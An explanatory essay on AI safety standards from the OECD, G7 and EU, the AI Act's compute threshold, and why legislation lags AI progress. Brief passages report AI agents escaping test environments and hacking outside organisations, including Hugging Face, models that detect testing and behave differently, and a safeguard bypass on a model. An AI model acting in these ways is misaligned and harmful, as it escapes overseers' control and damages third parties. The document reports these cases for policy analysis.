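# AI safety standards made by governments and the OECD, and why legislation falls behind AI

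## What an AI safety standard is and who makes one

An AI safety standard is an agreed description of what an AI developer should do to keep its system from causing serious harm. It covers which tests to run, what to publish, whom to tell when something goes wrong, and when to hold a system back. Governments, international organisations, engineering bodies and developers all write these standards, and most are not legally binding. They still matter because a parliament usually needs years to pass a law and bring it into force, and a developer may release several new systems in that time. Scholars of regulation call this the pacing problem, the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it. How far standards can replace legislation in the meantime depends a good deal on the meaning of "standard", a word people use for at least four different things.

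### Frontier models

Most of the current debate is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model is a single AI model that can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing data. A frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026 because newer models are more capable.

A changing definition suits conversation better than law, where a company needs to know whether a duty applies to it. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, uses the term models "with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. This definition also changes as models advance, but the Act sets a fixed threshold for presuming systemic risk, which a model crosses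 once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetical operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties that then apply, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents. Because the threshold is fixed, a model that crossed it two years ago stays above it even after better models have overtaken it, while a newer model that reaches the same ability with less computation may fall below. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

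### One requirement in four kinds of text

Official documents use "standard" in several senses without distinguishing them. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise both "common technical standards" and compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The declaration is itself a standard in another sense, a norm of conduct.

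The differences are easier to see with a single example requirement, that a developer should test a model for dangerous cyber capability before release. This means, roughly, the ability to find flaws in software and use them to break into other people's systems. In the table, the wording for the policy standard and the legal duty paraphrases real texts, while the wording for the technical standard and the safety framework is invented to show the form.

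| Kind of text | How the requirement reads | Who writes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy standard | Organisations should test at several points, in particular before deployment, and attend to offensive cyber capabilities | Governments, in this case the G7 | No court or regulator; governments and the public can apply pressure |
| Technical standard | "Run the model on task set A on an isolated network, ten attempts per task, with the tools in annex B; record the share solved" | Expert committees at a standards organisation | Nobody directly; an auditor can check it, and a contract or a law can demand it |
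| Safety framework | "If the model can break into a well-defended network unaided, we withhold it until safeguards C and D pass our tests" | The developer | The developer's own management, unless a law gives a regulator a say |
| Legal duty | Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to identify and mitigate those risks | A legislature, in this case the EU's | A regulator, in this case the European Commission, which can impose fines |

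The policy standard in the table comes from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code of October 2023. Its passage on cyber risk covers the ways a system can help someone discover a vulnerability, exploit it or use it in an operation, with the qualification that such capabilities can also serve defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The code sets no level of capability at which a developer should stop. A company could run the test, find the capability and release the model for its defensive uses without violating the code's wording. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is more general. Under it, AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions, but it has no provision specific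 to offensive cyber capability. The OECD kept it general because it wanted a text flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field.

A technical standard has to supply the details that a policy standard leaves out. Suppose two developers both truthfully report that they tested for cyber capability. One gave its model a single attempt at each task and no tools, while the other allowed a hundred attempts and provided hacking software. Their results cannot be compared, and the first developer may have missed capabilities that the second developer's test would have found. A technical standard specifies test conditions such as the number of attempts and the tools allowed. It is also the hardest of the four texts to write well, because the science of testing is immature. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, draws on the International AI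 Safety Report of 2026, which is the work of more than a hundred experts. It explains that tests often fail to predict behaviour in use because models can produce inflated scores and test environments can differ from the real world. A technical standard can therefore make results comparable even when they don't accurately predict how a model will behave in use.

A company's safety framework is its published account of which dangerous capabilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act, signatories commit to create such a framework, carry it out and keep it up to date, so that the systemic risks from their models stay "acceptable". The developer is the first to judge what is acceptable. The same article on the OECD site gives an example of this discretion. After Anthropic, an American developer, discovered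 that its Mythos model could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems, it made the unreleased model available to several organisations so that they could secure their own systems. That choice looks sensible, but it was up to Anthropic, and another developer with the same test result could have chosen differently.

The legal duty is not the most exact of the four. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the clause does not mention cyber capability or testing before release. The code of practice lists cyber offence among the systemic risks to examine, but the protocols themselves have to come from another source. The law is binding, but it relies for detail on texts that are not binding on their own.

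### Hard law and soft law

Hard law means rules that a court or regulator can enforce, such as statutes, regulations and binding treaties. Soft law consists of agreed norms that carry political weight but that nobody can enforce in court. The OECD produces both. A Decision of its Council binds every member country except those that abstained when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation, which is the form the Council chose for AI, is not legally binding, but the OECD describes it as a political commitment that adhering countries are expected to do their best to carry out.

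There are good reasons to choose a non-binding text, even though it is weaker than a binding one. Tee Wee Ang, an ethics specialist at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, defended UNESCO's non-binding text on AI in an interview with Arab News in September 2026. He said that AI was only just reaching the market when member states were moving towards adopting the text, and that a flexible framework lets governments adjust as the technology develops. He also considers legislation only one part of governance, alongside standards, regulatory guidance, impact assessments and institutions with the capacity to act.

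In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, says he has nothing against the content of non-binding declarations, but that they will not work without regulators to follow them up, because they have not worked before. This is an expert's judgement, and he cites no systematic evidence for it in the interview. It does not really conflict with Ang's argument about how easily a text can change, since a non-binding text can be up to date and still be widely ignored.

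The line between hard and soft law is also less firm than the definitions suggest, because a law can give legal effect to a voluntary document. The EU AI Act does this through harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators take it to have met the legal duty the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, describes the code as giving a presumption of conformity too. The Act does not use that phrase for the code, but CSET is surely right that signing it attracts providers because it brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Following the standard or the code is voluntary,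 but a provider that uses neither must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

### Who does what

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 countries, mostly wealthy democracies. Its members include the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and much of the EU, but not China or India. It collects data, compares policies and drafts common norms. Non-member countries can also adhere to these norms, and the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents to its AI principles, including the EU.

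The OECD's members normally decide by consensus. According to *Decision-making in the OECD* (2018), a blog post that summarises the organisation's founding convention and rules, Council decisions and recommendations normally need "mutual agreement", which means that no member objects. A country with doubts can abstain and let the others proceed, but any member can stop a text by objecting, so drafters have reason to choose wording that the least willing member can accept. One exception is the body that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where countries approve assessments of one another by "consensus minus one", according to a former OECD chief of staff writing in IPS Journal in October 2026.

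The OECD influences AI rules through national governments and, less visibly, through the definitions it publishes. It cannot fine a company, inspect its laboratories or order it to withdraw a model. The OECD reports that lawmakers in the EU, Japan and the United States have used its definitions of an AI system and the AI system lifecycle. Shared definitions make it more likely that rules in different jurisdictions cover the same products.

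The G7 is a smaller and looser group made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*). It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its leaders can agree on a text quickly, but they need someone else to maintain it. In the Hiroshima code, the G7 undertook to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD. The G7 presented the code as an interim measure, calling on organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

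Technical standards come from separate standards organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies, one for each country. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft its standards, and on AI it works jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, its counterpart for electrical technology. Separate certification firms, rather than ISO, check whether a company meets the standards. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC do similar work, but the European Commission can ask them for a standard to support an EU law, and that standard may then become a harmonised standard. Governments deliberately rely on these bodies. Adherents to the OECD Recommendation undertake to promote global technical standards, and the Hiroshima code encourages developers to help write them.

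Government AI institutes test frontier models, sometimes before release, and develop the methods for doing so. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in 2023 and renamed them in 2025 as the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that now have such an institute. CAISI gets access to models through voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. An institute that relies on developers' consent can discover a dangerous capability and tell the developer, but it cannot forbid the release. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also runs a "Zero Draft" project meant to speed up the writing of technical standards.

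No single body directs the organisations that make AI safety standards. A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal compares AI unfavourably with banking, where the Basel Committee works because the officials on it have roughly the same powers in their own countries. The official argues that few countries have an AI ministry, and that those ministries can neither investigate nor sanction companies.

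 The European Commission is a partial exception, since it has such powers over the most advanced models sold in the EU.

The lack of anyone in charge has become a more serious problem in late 2026. AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes incidents involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents escaped their developers' test environments. Some agents have broken into the systems of outside organisations, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed a call for a common evaluation framework. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but important parts of the rest of the Act have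 yet to take effect.

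## Why enacted laws fall behind AI

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Negotiation took about three of those five years. After legislators passed the Act, the remaining time went to preparing companies and regulators and writing detailed rules, while developers kept releasing models. A law can therefore be out of date on the first day it applies, even if it suited the technology when legislators voted for it.

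### How the EU AI Act took five years

Lawmaking starts when officials notice a problem and gather evidence. They draft a text, which legislators then negotiate. Once the law is in force, its duties usually begin in phases so that companies and regulators have time to prepare. Meanwhile, public bodies write secondary rules, the guidelines and procedures that specify how companies can meet the law's general duties. Enforcement comes last, though in practice the stages overlap, as the dates for the AI Act show.

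| Stage | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem and gathering evidence | The Commission published a white paper on AI and invited comments | February to June 2020 |
| Drafting | The Commission wrote and published its proposal | Up to April 2021 |
| Negotiating | The European Parliament and the member states' governments bargained over the text; OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | April 2021 to June 2024 |
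| Phasing in | The Act entered into force, then its bans on certain practices began, then its duties for general-purpose models | August 2024, February 2025, August 2025 |
| Writing secondary rules | The Commission issued guidelines for models with systemic risk, while work on technical standards continued | July 2025 onwards |
| Enforcing | The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 |
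| Phasing in the rest | Duties for high-risk systems begin | December 2027 and August 2028 |

The Commission had designed its proposal for problems such as facial recognition, according to *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, a New York Times article by Satariano and Kang that The Indian Express also published. ChatGPT arrived nineteen months into the process, and the negotiators had to add rules for powerful general-purpose models. By the time the Commission could enforce those rules, the most advanced products were AI agents. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament adopted the Act "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do".

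The longest delay affects high-risk systems, the AI Act's term for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Under the Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the duties for these systems were to begin in August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for product components. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by a year. According to its preamble, the postponement was needed because technical standards were late and the national authorities that supervise compliance were set up late.

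Even when the EU's rules took effect on schedule, the guidance on them came late. The Commission published its guidelines for models with systemic risk on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties they explain began, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The EU appointed the 60-member scientific panel that advises on frontier models only in June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. According to The Indian Express, the AI safety unit in the Commission office responsible for many of the rules had only about 40 people in September.

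### Nine months in California

California's SB 53, which places transparency and reporting duties on the largest AI developers, took a little under nine months to enact. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists its introduction on 7 January 2025 and the governor's signature on 29 September. Some of that time was routine waiting. The legislature could not act on the bill for a month after printing it, and a Senate committee then held it for another month along with other bills awaiting a decision. In September, near the end of the session, legislators suspended their own procedural rules three times to get the bill to a vote. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8.

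California had an easier task than the EU. It has one legislature and one governor, whereas the AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and a large enough majority of 27 governments. SB 53 also deals with a few large companies, while the AI Act covers systems ranging from chatbots to medical devices.

The nine months also leave out a lot of earlier work. The same senator, Scott Wiener, had introduced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Much of the work behind SB 53, from noticing the problem to drafting the rules and arguing for them, happened during that first attempt. Counting from February 2024, California took nearly twenty months to enact a law.

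### How far AI moves in the meantime

The effect of a slow law depends on how fast the technology is changing. A rough calculation puts the two together:

growth = 2^(T/D)

Here T is the time a law takes to enact, and D is the time some measure of AI capability takes to double. If T equals D, the measure doubles once before the law is enacted. If T is three times D, it doubles three times, reaching eight times its starting value.

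The usual measure for this purpose comes from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time of this horizon at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are about four months. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025, cites a range of four to seven months.

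| Period | T in months | D in months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 7 | about 48-fold |
| AI Act, proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 7 | about 512-fold |
| SB 53, introduction to signature | 9 | 4 | about 5-fold |
| SB 53, including the vetoed bill | 20 | 4 | about 32-fold |

The table uses the slower rate for the EU because most of the AI Act's negotiation took place before progress sped up. This probably makes the 63-month growth figure too low, because progress was faster in the last two years of that period. The results also depend heavily on the doubling time, D. If D is METR's 89 days instead of four months, growth over SB 53's nine months is about eightfold.

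This calculation is useful mainly for comparing laws with one another and for showing why an extra year of negotiation leaves a law further behind in 2026 than it did in 2021. A model that can complete tasks 48 times as long is not 48 times as dangerous, since a long programming job may be harmless and a short answer about a pathogen may be dangerous. The numbers don't measure reliability either, because a model with a four-hour time horizon still fails about half of the four-hour tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, and the best models have reached that level.

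### Too early or too late

The pacing problem, the difference in speed between technology and legislation, is difficult to solve by legislating sooner. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can change its course cheaply but knows too little about its effects to choose well. Later the effects are clear, but so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

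Lawmakers have had little time to learn about AI before the public came to depend heavily on it. The United Nations panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the internet took about 15 years from the arrival of the World Wide Web to reach a billion. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. In April 2021 the Commission could have regulated chatbots before the public relied on them, but it had little reason to think they would matter.

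The panel calls a related difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make decisions with large consequences, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. In Collingridge's account, policymakers eventually get the evidence they need, but the panel is concerned that evidence about AI keeps going out of date, because a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

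Laws fall behind AI partly because the tests used to measure models become outdated. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the panel. If a legislator had written a rule in January 2025 for exceptional models, it might have covered any model that scored above 50% on this test. By the time the rule could have gone through the EU's procedures, a score above 50% would no longer have been exceptional. Models may also have memorised the answers to published tests, and some can detect that they are being tested and could then behave differently. Governments see mostly the test data that developers choose to share.

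Acting early also has a drawback, since measures that come before clear evidence of a risk may turn out to be ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report* had already used the phrase "evidence dilemma" with this in mind. The report and the UN panel are not fully independent of each other, because Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the report, also co-chairs the panel.

The United Nations panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". The remedies it discusses include incident reporting and tracking how systems behave after release. A legislature can require both without first settling how dangerous AI is, because they are meant to help find that out. This seems a better use of an early law than trying to predict which capabilities will matter in five years.

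### The 10^25 threshold

The AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, shows how a rule can become outdated. The negotiators chose training computation because a developer can estimate it before release, and because at the time more computation had fairly reliably produced more capable models. The rule works well if few models cross the threshold and a model's abilities are mostly settled when training ends, but both conditions have become less true.

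By April 2025, four months before the duties began, about 30 publicly available models had crossed the threshold and two had passed 10^26, according to estimates in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). These counts suggest that the threshold no longer singled out only the most advanced models, though they don't translate directly into the number of models the Act covers. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

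The threshold can also miss capable models because developers have learned to improve results through inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries many solutions and picks the best, may do better without further training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and then lets it use 10,000 times as much computation for inference. The model might then perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. However, many techniques for using more inference stop helping after a certain point, so the loophole may be smaller than these figures suggest.

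The Act's preamble closes part of the gap by counting all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) therefore concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the threshold. Computation after release does not count, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold rules it compared attaches a duty to inference. Even the training figure is hard to verify, because no regime has an independent technical way to check what developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

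Changing the threshold would not solve both problems. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP, a recommendation that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites, would release older models from the extra duties but also let more small models with heavy inference escape them. Lowering it would do the reverse. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them to make good use of extra inference. This fits the technology better, but a regulator would have to decide which kinds of training qualify, and developers would have a reason to dispute its decisions.

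Under the Act, the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. This makes the law less rigid than its critics sometimes imply. But classifying models one at a time takes expertise, and the EU was still assembling its experts in the summer of 2026.

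The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, which is a measure it adopts under powers in an existing law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had still not committed to an update. An objection period of three to six months doesn't explain that delay. Some of the hesitation may be reasonable, since companies need to know in advance which rules will apply to them, and changing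 the threshold every year would make this harder.

### When governments move quickly

The EU can also legislate much faster than it did with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Omnibus, is dated 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) voted on amendments on 26 March and adopted its final position on 16 June. The Council followed on 29 June, according to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the Spanish law firm Garrigues. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal and six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems.

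The Omnibus is a counterexample, but a weaker one than its dates suggest. Amending a law is easier than designing one, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everybody, because without an agreement companies would have faced duties in August before the technical standards for them existed. The Omnibus also mainly gave companies more time. But it did add a new prohibition. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, subject to conditions on what the provider intended and which safeguards it put in place. That is little more than a year after the Omnibus was proposed.

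In June 2026, the United States restricted access to two AI models three days after their launch. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. On 12 June, it received an export-control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent the directive. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

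The government could act so quickly because it used powers it already had, which required no new law or vote. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it had seen this method uncover only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders could not check it against the letter. The company wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

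That distinction is reasonable, and it shows why slower procedures are useful. A developer that reads a statute can work out what it must do before releasing a model, whereas the June directive gave other companies little guidance. The directive also drew criticism abroad. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that at a G7 summit the following week, President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the response "strictly nationalist". Governments can also undo executive action as quickly as they take it. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its own compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

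Some rules need less updating than others. A duty to report serious incidents or answer a regulator's questions makes as much sense for a model that can work alone for a week as for one that can work alone for an hour. The Omnibus's ban on intimate images depends on what a system produces and whether the provider has taken reasonable precautions, so it would still apply if developers built image generators differently. Rules about conduct are therefore less affected by the growth calculated earlier than rules that name a capability or an amount of computation. But they are also vaguer, since someone has to decide which precautions are reasonable.

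Rules about conduct can still go out of date if they apply at the wrong stage. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model is released in Europe, which is sensible if the danger begins when customers get access. In July 2026, however, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The Indian Express reported that it is unclear whether the Act covers the incident, because it happened during testing. *Beyond Training* also criticises the Act's exemptions for models that developers use only internally. A higher compute threshold or a quicker vote would not have prevented this gap, because lawmakers had assumed that an unreleased model could do little harm outside the laboratory.

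### Slow procedures and political disagreement

Critics of slow legislation often blame every delay on the legislative process, and they are partly right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" (quoted in Business Standard). Darren Jones, a British member of parliament who has worked on technology policy, told the New York Times that governments think in years rather than weeks or months. California's month-long wait after a bill is printed applies however urgent the subject is, and would apply even if every legislator agreed.

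Other delays would end if the people involved agreed. In April 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, read Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release. That day she approached Jay Obernolte, a Republican colleague with a master's degree in AI, and the two quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later it had not come to a vote. The Indian Express reported that some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, others did not want to regulate an industry that Trump wished to leave alone, and companies lobbied hard while members argued over details. Procedure explains very little of the delay, since the drafting was quick and Congress can hold a vote when its leaders want one.

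The EU's ordinary legislative procedure can finish in about eight months when the institutions want the same thing, as it did for the Omnibus. The AI Act took 39 months under the same procedure. Some of the difference comes from the Act's size and from the rewriting after ChatGPT's release, but a good part must have come from bargaining.

The postponement of the high-risk duties is harder to classify. The official explanation is that standards and national authorities were late. The Indian Express also mentions changed priorities and a fear that regulation would weaken Europe against the United States and China. Both explanations can be true, because a government that has lost enthusiasm for a law is less likely to hurry the people preparing it. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, says the aim was to pass the law and "think about implementation later".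 By his account, poor planning caused the delay more than slow procedure or opposition did.

It is difficult to say how much of the delay lobbying causes. Reporters can establish that companies lobbied, but a legislator who votes against a bill may have been persuaded by a company, may fear losing investment to another country, or may think the bill is bad. France and Germany's request for a higher compute threshold served their own companies, but independent experts also advised revising the number. Disagreement about whether to regulate AI is normal in a democracy, and a legislature that takes time over it is not necessarily failing.

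Tee Wee Ang of UNESCO told Arab News that it is too early to conclude that AI has outpaced governments' ability to regulate it, although he thinks they must not move slowly. The Omnibus and the June directive partly support his view, since both show that governments can act quickly when they have a suitable power or enough agreement, but the stalled American bill is evidence against it.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the delay. More staff would help the Commission enforce the AI Act, and earlier work on standards might have let the EU keep the original dates for its high-risk rules, but neither would have advanced Trahan's bill. Non-binding standards don't have to wait for a parliament, though disagreement can still hold them up, especially at the OECD, which decides by consensus.

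## How the OECD makes an AI standard

The OECD wrote its first AI standard, the AI Recommendation, by consensus in twelve months. A committee decided to gather experts in May 2018, and ministers adopted the text in May 2019. It helped that the governments were agreeing on principles and didn't have to negotiate penalties, a regulator or a transition period. The OECD later spent more than two years defining an AI incident and designing a form for reporting one, which takes much more exact wording.

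### From expert group to revision

A Recommendation starts in one of the OECD's specialist committees, where officials from the member governments meet. For AI, this is the Digital Policy Committee. The dates in the table come from the OECD's published history of the AI Recommendation and from OECD (2024), a report to the Council on the Recommendation's first five years.

| Step | What happened | Time it took |
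|---|---|---|
| Expert group | The committee decided in May 2018 to form a group; more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 | About nine months |
| Committee draft | Officials turned the group's final paper into a draft and approved it on 14–15 March 2019 | About a month |
| Adoption | The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the text on 22 May 2019 | About ten weeks |
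| Adherence by non-members | Eight countries had joined by December 2023, and the EU by May 2024 | No deadline |
| Guidance | The OECD opened an online policy observatory in February 2020 and set up a working party on AI governance in 2022 | Began nine months after adoption |
| Report back | The committee reported to the Council in April 2024 | Five years after adoption |
| Revision | The Council changed the definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023 and the principles on 3 May 2024 | For the definition, 23 days from committee approval to adoption |

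The experts came from companies, trade unions, universities and civil society as well as from governments, and their agreements did not commit any country to anything. Governments took over at the committee stage, where a delegation that disliked a sentence could hold up the draft. The Council needed only ten weeks, presumably because the same governments had already agreed on the text.

The eight non-member countries are Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU joined in 2024. According to a paper by the Council of the EU (2024), the Commission presented the Recommendation to officials from the member states on 23 April, and none had reservations. The next step was approval by ministers without debate, and by 3 May the OECD counted the EU among the Recommendation's adherents.

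The AI Act took about four and a half years from the first official groundwork to entry into force, while the Recommendation took one year. California's SB 53 took under nine months from its introduction, so a single legislature with a narrow bill can be as quick as the OECD. The OECD saves more time after adoption, because a Recommendation needs no transition period, secondary rules or enforcement authority.

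The OECD also revises its standards quickly once it begins. It changed its definition of an AI system in 23 days, while the European Commission spent longer than that deciding whether to propose a new compute threshold. But the OECD was slow to begin, revising the definition almost a year after ChatGPT's release and the principles seventeen months after. The next report to the OECD Council is due by May 2029, and later ones may be as much as ten years apart. The OECD can make revisions before a report is due, as it did in 2023, but only if someone asks for them.

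The OECD tracks what adherents do by inviting national officials twice a year to report their AI policies to the observatory. By January 2024, the observatory listed 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 adherents had a national AI strategy. The OECD concluded that adherents were carrying out the Recommendation. That conclusion is generous, because governments report on themselves and many would have written an AI strategy after 2019 anyway. There is better evidence in the fact that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye built the principles into their national strategies, and several legislatures copied the OECD's definition of an AI system.

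### What the 2024 revision added on safety

The May 2024 revision added the most concrete safety provision. Under paragraph 1.4(b), mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Overriding a system means stopping or reversing what it is doing, repairing it means changing it so that it stops misbehaving, and decommissioning it means taking it out of use.

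The paragraph doesn't specify who should have these abilities, how quickly they should work or how anyone would test them. A developer has all three abilities over a model it runs on its own servers, but none over copies that other people have downloaded to their own machines. The Recommendation leaves open whether publishing a model this way breaches the principle. Using any of the three abilities also depends on somebody noticing the behaviour, which is the weak point in the Medicare case described below.

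This OECD provision has covered every AI system since May 2024, but nobody enforces it. The EU AI Act has a stricter version that is enforceable, but it covers only high-risk systems and starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The revision also widened the list of dangers that safeguards should address to include use outside a system's intended purpose and misuse, whether intentional or not. The OECD moved risk management under the principle of accountability and added that developers should co-operate on it with their suppliers and users.

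Companies are also supposed to follow "responsible business conduct", a term from the OECD's older work on multinational firms. The main method in that work is due diligence, which the OECD's general guidance of 2018 describes as a cycle in which a company looks for harm in its operations and supply chain, prevents or reduces it, checks whether the measures worked, reports publicly and helps repair the damage. For AI, the supply chain includes the providers of data, models and computing power. This suits a field in which one company's product can contain another company's model, though due diligence still leaves a company to judge its own risks first.

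### How the definition entered other laws

The OECD's 2023 definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The definition adds that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

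The EU and the OECD influenced each other's definitions of AI. The OECD's original 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and did not list content among the outputs. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 borrowed much of this definition, added content to the outputs, and limited the law to software built with certain listed techniques. The OECD then added content too, to make clear that its definition covered generative AI. It also dropped the requirement that people define the objectives, which fitted badly with systems that learn their objectives from data. The OECD Council adopted this version in November 2023. A month later, the EU's negotiators reached political agreement on the Act, using the OECD's new definition in place of the list of techniques.

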